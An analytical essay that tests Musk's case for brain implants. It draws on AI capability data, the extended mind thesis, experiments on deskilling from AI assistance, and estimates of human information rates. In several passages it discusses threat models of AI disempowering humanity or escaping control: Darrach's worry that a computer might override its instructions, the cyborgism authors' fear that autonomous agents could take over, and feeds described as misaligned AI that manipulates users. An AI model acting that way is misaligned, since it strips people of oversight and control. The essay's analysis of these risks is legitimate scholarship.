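AI has progressed quickly so far. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizon", the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's original results showed it doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026 METR added tasks that would take people far longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*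 that the abilities that matter for AI research are still growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

The tasks are mostly software work with answers that a computer can check, and models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for the obsolescence premise because governing a country involves a lot of judgement and few answers that can be checked automatically. However, this is a weakness of current models, and the premise is about superintelligence.

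The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary paid work. AI agents attempt real freelance projects, and the score is the share of results that reviewers consider at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored about 21%. Reviewers still judged the best AI's work worse than a professional's on more than half of the projects, down from nearly all of them a year earlier.

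The effect on jobs is much harder to see. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

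Employers may be slow to reorganise around new tools, or jobs may involve more than the tests measure. Either way, the employment figures don't yet show people in general losing their economic importance. They don't rule out a later loss either, since wages in the simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues grow before they collapse.

### Could people keep their rights without being useful?

Many people already live well without doing work that an employer would pay for. Pensioners and heirs have legal claims on what others produce, and those claims don't depend on their intelligence. People might similarly own the machines. Shareholders in an AI company could live on dividends without understanding anything the AI did, even if the only jobs left for them paid five cents an hour. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership or government payments could keep people prosperous for a time.

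This is a good answer to the idea that less capable beings must end up without rights. But someone has to enforce legal rights. Today, the judges, police officers and voters who protect pensioners are human, and most of them expect to grow old. Governments have seized property and revoked rights even when they still needed people, and they might find this easier if they no longer needed them. Many people also own no shares, so protecting existing property would do little for them.

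People could also keep their formal rights but lose the practical ability to use them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that still has legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, but can't realistically turn it off because it has no workable alternative. This is the same problem as Minsky's food-supply example. The paper doesn't treat this outcome as inevitable, and suggests maintaining independent fallback systems and human expertise, and testing the switch to them.

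*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how that expertise could disappear. Institutions bypass human judgement because it is slow and expensive. People then get less practice using it, which makes bypassing them look even more sensible the next time. Eventually they can still vote but no longer know enough to challenge the AI systems' decisions. Laws protecting people's property wouldn't prevent this, but laws requiring institutions to keep trained people in important roles might help.

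### Pets never designed their owners

The comparison with pets also leaves out that people are building the machines. A cat has no say in its owner's character, but AI developers can try to make a system that cares about people and accepts correction. Wozniak may have had something like this in mind when he said, "We're at least the gods originally," as quoted in The Independent's *Robots will make us into their pets, warns Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak*.

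This weakens the analogy considerably, because people don't have to rely on luck for the machines' goodwill, though they do have to succeed at alignment. Darrach already described the difficulty in 1970. Programmers could instruct a computer to check whether its important decisions were good for people, but a computer able to write its own programs might write one that overrode the instruction.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if every AI system did what its user asked, because companies and governments would keep asking for things that reduced everyone else's role. Also, only some people design AI. Most of humanity has little more say in how the leading companies train their models than a cat has in choosing its owner.

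### Vallor's objection to the word "superhuman"

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the ranking of AI above humans that makes the comparison to pets seem natural. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she recalls asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". She thinks talk of superhuman AI encourages people to treat speed and accuracy as what matters about being human, and so to value their own agency less. She doesn't deny that AI is dangerous or that governments need to control it better.

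Some of what she wrote about AI systems is out of date. In 2024 she described tools that answered questions and painted pretty pictures, but today's agents complete some projects as well as a professional would. Her main point doesn't depend on how capable AI is, since an AI could do every freelance project well and still feel nothing.

Vallor's objection doesn't answer the wage example, because an employer can replace workers with machines that are cheaper and good enough, even if they aren't "more than human". The same is true of a government that replaces soldiers with drones. Her objection is more effective against the claim that being less capable means deserving less say. Democracies don't give extra votes to people who solve problems quickly. If citizens came to believe that a vote was a reward for being useful, they might resist less when someone proposed letting machines decide,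 which would make the prediction that they would become pets more likely to come true.

### What would an implant change?

There is a serious risk that unaugmented people will lose much of their economic and political weight if AI comes to do nearly everything better and more cheaply. How much they lose will depend partly on who owns the AI and on what governments do while they still need their citizens. Musk now thinks humans will probably lose control, but in 2016 he made a stronger claim by offering an implant as the way to avoid that.

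Kulveit and colleagues propose four remedies that don't require brain implants: measuring how much influence people are losing, preventing AI from gaining too much of it, strengthening human control over important institutions, and finding ways to keep whole societies aligned with human interests.

Coupling people more closely to AI might speed up the loss of human control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that before people compete directly with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. Those teams could drive out people who work without AI if they are more efficient, even if their work reflects people's values less well. A growing share of important work would then drift away from what people value, even though humans were involved in all of it.

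An implant would also have to make a person and an AI together more valuable than the AI alone. Customers who could hire the AI that designs ten posters an hour for $0.50 would pay more to add a person only if the person made the posters better, or if they liked knowing that a human took part. Otherwise, a faster connection to the AI wouldn't raise the person's wage. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work could likewise use the AI without them.

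## Are people already cyborgs?

At the conference where he compared future humans to house cats, Musk also said that people were already cyborgs, part biological and part machine. Raw Story's *Elon Musk explains why we're already cyborgs* (2016) quotes his reason: "You have a digital version of yourself, a partial version of yourself online", such as in emails and on social media. He thought this gave people "super powers", according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk says humans are already cyborgs* (2016). A year later he told Urban of Wait But Why that one person with a laptop could outdo an Empire State Building full of people with calculators, and that leaving a phone behind felt "like missing limb syndrome".

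If the phone and the laptop are already part of the person, an implant changes only the connection. Musk made this point to Urban: "The thing that would change is the interface." Dezeen reports that at the Dubai summit he predicted a "closer merger" of biological and digital intelligence, which implies that some merger has already happened.

### Why the claim matters to the argument

Many people would recoil from having surgeons connect their brain to a computer. They might mind less if they thought of the implant as a faster version of a device they carry all day. Urban writes that people are cyborgs and will go on being cyborgs, so it "probably makes sense to upgrade".

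The claim also answers the objection that merging is unnatural. Urban takes Musk to mean that capabilities make someone a cyborg, whether they come from inside or outside the skull. On this view a phone is as much a part of its owner as their vocal cords, since both carry thoughts from one brain to another.

This answers the objection that implants are unnatural, since spectacles and writing are unnatural too and few people want to give them up. But there are better objections. An implant is harder to put aside than a phone, because removing it takes surgery. The hacker Urban warns about could also alter the owner's thoughts directly, whereas someone who sees a false message on a hacked phone may doubt it. People can therefore accept phones and still refuse implants, just as they can wear glasses without agreeing to an eye operation.

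Familiarity can also stop people from asking about such differences. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, warns that many people are getting used to a push to digitise the whole world, including humanity.

Musk's evidence doesn't show that a phone is part of its user. A crane lets its operator lift ten tonnes without becoming part of the operator's body, and people can badly miss a dog that isn't part of their body either. He needs to explain when a tool becomes part of a person.

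### Otto's notebook

Nearly twenty years before Neuralink, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The Extended Mind* that a tool can be part of a person's thinking. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape in the imagination takes about a second, while turning it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select the button. Players often turn a shape on the screen just to see whether it will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a neural implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. They argue that if the implant's work is part of the player's thinking, the button's work should be too. The only obvious difference is that the implant is inside the skull, and whether that matters is the point in dispute.

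Musk makes this comparison in the opposite direction from Clark and Chalmers, who start with the implant and conclude that the button is just as good. He starts with the phone and concludes that people should get an implant.

Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps a notebook of whatever he needs to remember. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about it too, recalls the address and walks there. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

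They don't extend this to every tool. Otto's notebook has four features that make it a good case:

1. It is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is there because he did.

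Clark and Chalmers aren't sure that the fourth is necessary, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing.

Clark and Chalmers don't include a fast connection among their criteria for counting a tool as part of the mind. They consider the objection that Inga's memory is much better connected to the rest of her mind than Otto's notebook is to his. They respond with the example of Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain. They argue that Lucy still believes what she remembers, as long as she doesn't have to struggle to retrieve it.

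If phones are already part of their owners despite the slow link between them, a slow link can't be what stops an AI from becoming part of someone, which is a problem for Musk's argument. He could reply that being part of a person is a matter of degree, and that a faster link increases the degree. But this theory depends mostly on access and trust, so he would need a different one.

Otto's case also shows that a tool can be part of someone's mind without keeping them in control. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who wrote down 51st Street by mistake, so he believes the wrong address and walks to it. They leave open whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had forged in his notebook, but either way he would follow it, and the forger would control where he went.

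Clark later called people "natural-born cyborgs", also the title of his 2003 book. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2015) explains the phrase as the view that biological and technological materials jointly make up human minds. In a 2025 article, *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, Clark applied the idea to chatbots and similar systems, arguing that building hybrid thinking systems is basic human nature. If he is right, merging in this loose sense is natural. It also doesn't require surgery. In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006), a reply to his critics, he maintained that minds like ours can extend into the world without radically new technologies.

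### Does a connection make something part of you?

He was answering two critics, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, who then replied. Their paper *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke. Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was coupled to the mathematician.

The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa use the term "coupling-constitution fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a thing is part of a thinker's mind because it is closely connected to the thinker. The nerves that make a muscle contract, for example, are connected to the muscle but aren't part of it.

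Adams and Aizawa argue that whether a process counts as thinking depends on what kind of process it is. They propose that thinking must involve representations that don't get their meaning from social convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it would. The words in Otto's notebook get their meaning in the same way, but Inga's memory of the museum doesn't depend on such an agreement. Adams and Aizawa concede that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive, and present their view as the one that current evidence favours.

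Some of that evidence is out of date. They pointed out that brains can handle language and recognise faces in varied conditions, while mobile phones, personal computers and other devices can't, but phones now do both. A tool may also not be disqualified by processing information differently from the brain. *Enacting Media* quotes Clark's view that external tools matter because they "complement our individual cognitive profiles".

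Better AI doesn't help Musk much here, though. A system that can hold a conversation and carry out a project seems more like a second thinker than a notebook. Clark and Chalmers would still allow it to be part of someone's mind, since they think one partner in an unusually interdependent couple could store some of the other's beliefs. They mention the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names and relied on his wife, Nell, to remember them for him. But she remained a separate person with her own wishes. So even the theory most favourable to Musk can't establish the agency premise.

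### Phones, search engines, feeds and assistants

Clark and Chalmers' conditions give different results for different technologies, even when they run on the same phone. The table applies the conditions to typical use.

| Technology | Constantly consulted | Easy to access | Automatically trusted | Accepted in the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone (the owner's notes and contacts) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
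| Search engine | Often | Yes, with a signal | Sometimes | Mostly no |
| Recommendation feed | Opened often, but seldom to look something up | No, because software selects the items | Varies | No |
| AI assistant | By heavy users | Yes | It varies, and is risky | Mostly no |

A phone's contact list works like Otto's notebook. The owner typed in their sister's number and now looks it up without wondering whether it is right. Musk's claim is quite plausible for this sort of information. But a contact list doesn't give anyone superpowers, and the abilities that impressed him, such as getting an instant answer from Google, come from other people's computers.

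In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet was "likely to fail on multiple counts", except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. That describes many people today. Their searches still mostly fail the fourth condition, because most search results are new to the person searching. Without that condition, someone might count as already believing any page they could easily find and would trust. Philosophers call this problem "cognitive bloat", and Kirchhoff, in *Extended cognition and constitution*, treats it as a serious threat to arguments that rest on a tool doing the same job as the brain.

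The feed is the weakest candidate for being part of a person. People don't consult it as Otto consults his notebook, and they can't call up a particular item when they need it, because a company's software selects what comes next. Yet a feed may influence its users far more than their contact list does, so how strongly a technology affects someone is a poor guide to whether it is part of them.

An AI assistant is harder to classify. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates two claims in Clark and Chalmers' argument, one about stored beliefs and another about processing, such as sums done on a calculator that someone always carries. The four conditions are about beliefs, while an assistant mostly does processing. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, think generative AI needs its own category, which they call "midtended" because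 it falls between creation directed by a person's own mind and extended thinking. If someone begins an email and accepts the ending an assistant offers, they have approved that ending but may never have intended it before it appeared.

Trust raises a bigger difficulty. In the later version of the conditions that Adams and Aizawa quote, Clark requires that information from the tool "should not usually be subject to critical scrutiny". So an assistant comes closer to being part of its user's mind as the user stops checking what it produces. It is reasonable not to check a sister's phone number, but staying in charge of a system that may be wrong or may have aims of its own depends on checking what it produces.

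### Altman's version is a warning

Altman also thinks that the merge has begun, but his evidence is that devices exploit people's weaknesses, whereas Musk's is that people use devices to do remarkable things. In a footnote to his 2017 essay, Altman predicts that "attention hacking" will be this generation's sugar epidemic. He writes that he can "still wistfully remember" having an attention span, and that he is angry more often but puts the anger to productive use less often.

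Both descriptions can fit the same person on the same day. An accountant might use a spreadsheet all morning to do work that once needed a whole office, then spend the evening on videos she didn't mean to watch. Only the spreadsheet work looks like a good reason to want a closer connection to computers.

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman calls social media feeds "an example of misaligned AI", because they understand people's short-term preferences and exploit something in the brain that overrides their long-term ones. In a 2017 essay, he had listed the same feeds among the signs that the merge was under way. Together, the two essays imply that people have begun by merging with a misaligned AI. They have done so just by looking at and tapping a screen, so an AI can evidently influence people a great deal over a slow link.

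The 2025 essay also gives merging a smaller role. Altman expects it to happen slowly, with some people deciding to "plug in" and many others living much as before. His suggested path doesn't involve connecting brains to machines. It is to solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

Other writers who think people have already merged are no more reassuring about control. Gardels (2026), in *We Are Already Post-Human*, reports the view of N. Katherine Hayles, who wrote *Bacteria to AI*, that people already live in deep symbiosis with computers. Gardels adds that such a symbiosis by definition blurs who or what is in control. *Instrumental succession*, a 2026 paper, calls the merger "a present reality" because language models are built out of human thought. It also observes that a few powerful people and organisations are setting the terms through their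 commercial and technical decisions, often without much deliberation.

### What happens when the assistant goes away?

If people are already joining their minds to AI assistants, the effects on the human mind should be observable. The best recent evidence comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 participants. The first two experiments tested participants on fractions, and the third tested them on reading comprehension.

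In the first experiment, 354 Americans recruited online worked through 12 fraction problems. About half had an assistant running GPT-5 in a sidebar. It already had each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and get it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the control group. They also skipped 20%, compared with 11% in the control group, although a wrong answer carried no penalty.

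Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in that comparison. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants from the control group but kept those who got their answers from the AI. The second experiment, with 667 recruits, fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, which was small but still statistically significant. The difference in skipping was no longer significant.

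How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so asking for answers may not have caused the difference, even though the groups had done about equally well on the pretest.

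These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and participants earned the same however well they did. The control group had also just practised on a dozen similar problems, while many of the others had let the AI solve them. The results may therefore reflect missed practice more than any loss of ability. We can't infer from them what years of using an assistant would do.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who asked for AI help in the middle phase of the study later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute on their own, against 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. The comparison is descriptive, and people who found the puzzles harder may simply have been more likely to ask. The study also found that people did better with the AI than without it, so their assisted results could easily mislead them about their own skill.

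Evidence on longer periods is more limited. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Bastani and others in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse afterwards without it, though a version designed to tutor them reduced the harm. They also cite a 2025 study by Barcaui that found lasting declines among undergraduates after AI-assisted coursework, the closest of these results to a finding about memory. They consider much of the other research on lost skills weak because it is correlational or has small samples.

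The findings on judgement are mixed. *The association between generative AI use and university students’ critical thinking* describes a randomised study in which students using ChatGPT wrote essays roughly as good as those of students helped by a human expert, but planned and monitored their own work less. The researchers called this "metacognitive laziness". The review also cites studies in which AI produced small to medium gains in higher-order thinking by giving feedback and helping students compare options.

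Defenders of the extended mind could welcome some of these results. Clark and Chalmers predict that removing the external part of a coupled system will reduce what it can do, just as removing part of a brain would. Otto, for example, can't find the museum without his notebook. But the experiments compare people who have lost the assistant with people who never had one, and the first group does worse. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias, who work within the extended-cognition approach, also worry that generative AI will reduce students' own cognitive activity (*Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, 2025).

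For most purposes a person might not care, as long as the assistant is always available. Control is an exception, because someone who can judge an AI's plan only with the AI's help has no independent way to notice that the plan is bad.

### Cyborgs without implants

*Cyborgism*, a 2023 post on the discussion forum LessWrong by AI safety researchers Nicholas Kees Dupuis and janus (a pseudonym), proposed a close partnership between humans and AI that was meant to keep the human in charge. Its "cyborg" was a person with no implant who worked with a language model through specialised software to speed up alignment research.

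The plan relied on base models, which are language models that have learned to continue text but haven't been trained further to act as helpful assistants. Base models drift off the subject and have no stable goals. AI companies treated these traits as defects to fix, but Dupuis and janus thought they made the models relatively safe. They feared that fixing them would help create autonomous agents that could take control from humans, so they proposed to leave the models as they were and have the human supply the goals.

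Dupuis and janus's main example of a suitable tool was Loom. In Loom, the model writes several continuations of a text, and each can branch again, so the text grows like a tree. The user jumps between branches, prunes the bad ones and develops the promising ones. Over time, users learn how the model tends to behave and how to steer it. Dupuis and janus described such tools as "high-bandwidth", though the tools ran on an ordinary computer.

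Musk hopes that a close enough link will bring a superintelligence under human control. In proposing cyborgism, Dupuis and janus wanted the human to work with a system that had little will of its own, which they contrasted with a "genie" that carries out a wish on its own. This makes human control much more plausible, although the model still writes the branches from which the user chooses.

They were modest about what it could achieve. They expected a powerful autonomous agent to disempower humanity eventually unless people coordinated to prevent it, and wanted to get as much useful research as possible out of the models before then. They also acknowledged that the work might speed up AI development in general.

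According to *The Compleat Cybornaut* (ukc10014, 2023), participants in two training programmes for safety researchers, AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, worked on the idea in 2023. But the industry then built the agents that the post had warned against. In his 2025 essay, Altman celebrated the arrival of agents "that can do real cognitive work", and people now mostly use models that companies have trained to pursue tasks. Dupuis has since co-founded Mosaic Labs, which is developing a platform where AI facilitates discussion to help groups reason together.

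### If people have already merged, why get an implant?

The claim that people are already cyborgs does little to support the case for implants. If people have already merged with their devices in the way that matters, they can improve the merger without surgery by using better software, as the cyborgism researchers tried to do. Musk would answer that today's merger is too slow to be of much use, but then his argument depends on whether the slow connection between people and their devices is really the obstacle.

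If today's merger is more like the one Altman describes, a closer link could make things worse. The company behind a feed has to infer what holds someone's attention from their taps and pauses. An implant that read the brain might give the company a more direct measure, and if it also wrote to the brain, the user could no longer avoid the feed by looking away from a screen.

An advocate could reply that feeds manipulate people because companies designed them to hold attention, and that an implant could instead connect its user to an AI that served the user. An implant could do this, but so could an ordinary phone.

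## Is the slow link between brain and computer the obstacle?

Musk's case for a brain implant depends on the claim that people can't share in AI's abilities because their link to the computer is too slow.

At the Dubai summit in 2017, Elon Musk said computers communicate at "a trillion bits per second" and people, who mostly type on a phone, at about 10, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk says humans need to merge with machines*. In August 2024 he put the human rate lower, at less than one bit per second averaged over a day, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. He hoped Neuralink's users would reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and "maybe" a megabit (a million bits) per second within five years. Without a faster link, he said, even a benign AI would get bored waiting for people to produce a few words, which he compared to "talking to a tree."

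### Counting the bits in typing and speech

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty such answers can pick out one item from about a million, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. More generally, an outcome with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a predictable outcome, such as the "u" after a "q" in English, carries very little information.

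If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each would carry about 4.75 bits. But English is so predictable that the true average is far lower. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, use Claude Shannon's estimate of about one bit per character. An expert typist manages 120 words a minute, or two words a second, and a word has about five characters:

2 words × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second

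A comfortable speaking pace of 160 words a minute is about 13 bits per second. Most people type much more slowly than the expert. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *The speed of human thought lags far behind your internet connection* gives an average of 51 words a minute, which is about 4 bits per second.

Estimates of the information rate of speech vary with how much of the language's predictability researchers remove. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites one estimate of about 39 bits per second, based on the sounds of speech, and another of about 13, based on words. Zheng and Meister accept that the higher figure is of the same order of magnitude as theirs, but point out that it still includes much of the redundancy in language.

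Musk's figure of 10 bits per second for typing on a phone is therefore reasonable. At one bit per character it is generous, since it would require an expert's speed, but at 4.75 bits per character it is only about 25 words a minute. His figure of a trillion bits per second for a computer is less useful as a comparison, because it covers all the raw data a machine can move, including every pixel of a video, while the typing figure counts only what changes the text. At one bit per character, an AI that wrote 100 words a second would produce about 500 bits per second. That is 50 times as fast as the expert, while Musk's figures imply that the computer is 100 billion times as fast.

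His estimate that people average less than one bit per second over a day mistakenly treats a token as one bit. He reasoned that a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates 86,400 tokens in a day. But a token is a chunk of text, often a whole word, and carries several bits. At five bits per word, his conclusion is still right for anyone who speaks and writes fewer than about 17,000 words a day. It doesn't help his case, though, because if people can speak at 13 bits per second but average less than one, the link they already have is idle most of the time.

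A link of one megabit per second could carry 200,000 words every second, roughly the length of *Moby Dick*, and it is hard to see what anyone would use that capacity for. Musk himself told Fridman that having to compress ideas into a few words may be healthy, because it forces people to work out what matters most. He thought a higher data rate would probably make communication "far more verbose".

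### Ten bits per second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, wanted to know how fast people can turn information into behaviour. They reviewed measurements from the better part of a century. For each task they estimated how many different things a person might do in the next second, ignoring differences that don't affect the result. A typist who hits a key a little harder still produces the same letter, for example. They write this as

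*I* = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*C*)

where *H*(*A*) is the uncertainty about what the person will do, and *H*(*A*|*C*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. What remains is noise.

Zheng and Meister use blindfolded speedcubing to argue that their measurements don't just reflect how fast people can move their fingers. In this sport, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. In one record solve of 12.78 seconds, the competitor spent about 5.5 seconds studying the cube. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 11.8 bits per second. If hands were the main constraint, he should have needed far longer to turn the cube than to study it, but the two took similar amounts of time. Meister told The Transmitter that neither the fingers nor the larynx is "a tight bottleneck".

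The table shows some of the rates they collected or worked out.

| Activity | How the figure arises | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Expert typing | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
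| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters a second | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | Glimpses of half a second | 30–50 |

These are rough estimates, and several are based on the performance of world champions. Even the fastest rate is tiny compared with what the senses take in. A single cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister estimate that the rate of sensory input is about 100 million times that of behaviour, and they know of no convincing explanation for the gap.

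Zheng and Meister call the belief that people have far more going on inside than they can express "the Musk illusion". At 10 bits per second, a person could do any of about 1,000 things in the next second. They suggest that having so many options makes it feel as if all of them were happening at once, although the person will do only one. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would be enough. If thought itself is this slow, a faster connection would add little.

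### Is there a faster stream of thought inside?

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious control of walking and balance. That control does take a great deal of information, but it isn't information Musk wants to send to an AI. For conscious tasks, Sauerbrei found the argument "pretty airtight".

Matt Angle of Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, also accepts a figure of 10 to 50 bits per second. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he writes that a telephone modem from 1959 could transmit everything a person wants to do. He still thinks implants should record much more than that. An implant may need detailed recordings to extract a simple intention, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. Angle also argues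 that people want rich experiences, such as seeing the Grand Canyon rather than reading about it. Both are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but neither gives a healthy person more to say to an AI. Angle's company would benefit if people believed that their bodies limited their minds, which makes his concession more persuasive.

A harder problem for Zheng and Meister is that information rate can only be measured through behaviour. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, is sceptical of Musk's vision but leaves open the possibility of a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that behaviour doesn't reveal. Nobody has measured such a stream, and there is some indirect evidence against it from two limits that slow hands can't explain. Chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, and people at a noisy party follow one conversation even though their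 ears pick up many.

Even if an implant found a faster stream, its user would still have to decide which parts of it to send. Jiang points out that a word can become active in the brain's language system while the person is still choosing between several words, or has decided not to speak. More electrodes would pick up more of these candidate words, but the person would still have to select and confirm one. The neuroscientist Tony Zador told Scientific American that neural engineering may not get around the limit.

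*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) calls the figure of 10 bits per second contested and cites an older estimate of about 40 for conscious processing. If 40 is right, and an implant could transmit all of it, an average typist, at 4 bits per second, could communicate ten times as fast. Dictation would already give them about a third of that rate without surgery. Musk is also right that output is slower than input, since people can read two or three times as fast as they comfortably speak, but all of these rates are far below a megabit per second.

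A faster link *into* the brain would face a similar limit. The optic nerve can already carry up to about 100 million bits per second, and people use very little of that capacity. Jiang also doubts that a device could install a physical skill, because a pattern of activity copied from one pianist's brain would have to suit another person's hands, muscles and past practice. He leaves open whether an implant could write facts or abstract concepts into the brain, which is closer to what someone would need to share in a superintelligence's understanding.

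### How much time would a faster link save?

A standard formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows how much faster a whole job gets when only one part of it speeds up. Let *p* be the share of the time that goes on communicating with the computer, and *k* the factor by which the link improves. The job as a whole then gets faster by a factor of

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

The term 1 − *p* is the share of time spent on everything else, such as thinking, which the link doesn't change. If someone types for 1 minute in 10, then *p* is 0.1, and even an infinitely fast link makes them only 1.11 times as fast. If they type for 9 minutes in 10, an infinitely fast link makes them 10 times as fast. With a link ten times faster, the two figures are 1.10 and 5.3, so the person who mostly thinks gets almost all of their possible speedup from the first tenfold improvement.

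A judge deciding a case, a scientist checking a proof and a minister choosing between two budgets are all close to the first example, because they spend most of their time working out what to say. Copying out a handwritten manuscript is closer to the second, as is writing a message by picking letters with a cursor. A paralysed person who writes this way knows what they want to say and spends nearly all their time getting it out, so a faster interface can transform their life. That doesn't show that a faster interface would do much for a healthy person trying to govern a superintelligence.

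People can also easily mistake other tedious work for a slow link. Licklider spent hours plotting graphs, for example, and computers solved that problem by plotting them for him.

Musk's argument may be strongest when applied to directing AI agents. Loosmore (2026), in *Leverage Laws*, divides the hours of human work an agent replaces by the hours a person spends specifying the task, answering the agent's questions and reviewing the result. As agents improve and learn more about their user, the time for questions and review could shrink towards zero, but the person would still have to supply whatever is new about the task. Loosmore concludes that for a one-off task, only faster human input can then raise the limit on this ratio.

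Suppose an agent can do 40 hours of work from a 1,200-word brief. The brief contains about 6,000 bits and takes ten minutes to type at 10 bits per second, so each hour of typing produces 240 hours of work. A link ten times as fast would raise that to 2,400 hours, but only if the person could also think of the brief ten times as fast. If they need an hour to decide what they want and 50 minutes to check the result, typing takes 10 of the 120 minutes, and an instantaneous link would make them 1.09 times as fast overall.

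Shared context is a simpler way to save those ten minutes. Loosmore notes that people need to convey less when they and the agent have more context in common. An assistant that remembers a client's last ten projects may need 100 words where a new one needs 1,200. Recurring tasks also save time, because one brief can serve for many runs.

### What would a brain do among faster machines?

In June 2026, an OpenAI employee known as roon raised the more basic objection that a biological brain has no clear role among much faster machines. A perfect link doesn't solve this, because the brain is still slow. Suppose a task takes one minute of an AI's time and nine minutes of human thought. Even with an instant link, the pair needs ten minutes, while the AI alone needs one. If the results are equally good, a company has an obvious reason to leave the human out.

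Zheng and Meister similarly argue that today's roads suit creatures that process 10 bits per second, and that people could rebuild them for machines that process thousands once the last human driver retires. They advise humans to keep off such roads, as snails should keep off highways.

The best reply to roon is that setting a goal takes little information. A taxi passenger gives an address and leaves thousands of small steering corrections to the driver. Picking one plan out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and picking one out of a million takes about 20, or two seconds at Zheng and Meister's rate. Jiang describes the same thing happening within a single person, who decides which face of a Rubik's cube to turn and leaves the rest to practised movements, touch and the cube's mechanism. A slow human could similarly direct a fast AI by choosing its goals, without following each step.

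This is a good reply, but it makes directing an AI sound easier than it would be. A person can name the best of a million plans in two seconds, but finding out which one is best could take years. A short instruction also leaves a lot for the AI to fill in, so the result depends on whether the AI understands and respects what the person wants, which is the alignment problem again. In some settings, such as combat, even two seconds may be too long.

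### If goals need few bits, a keyboard is enough

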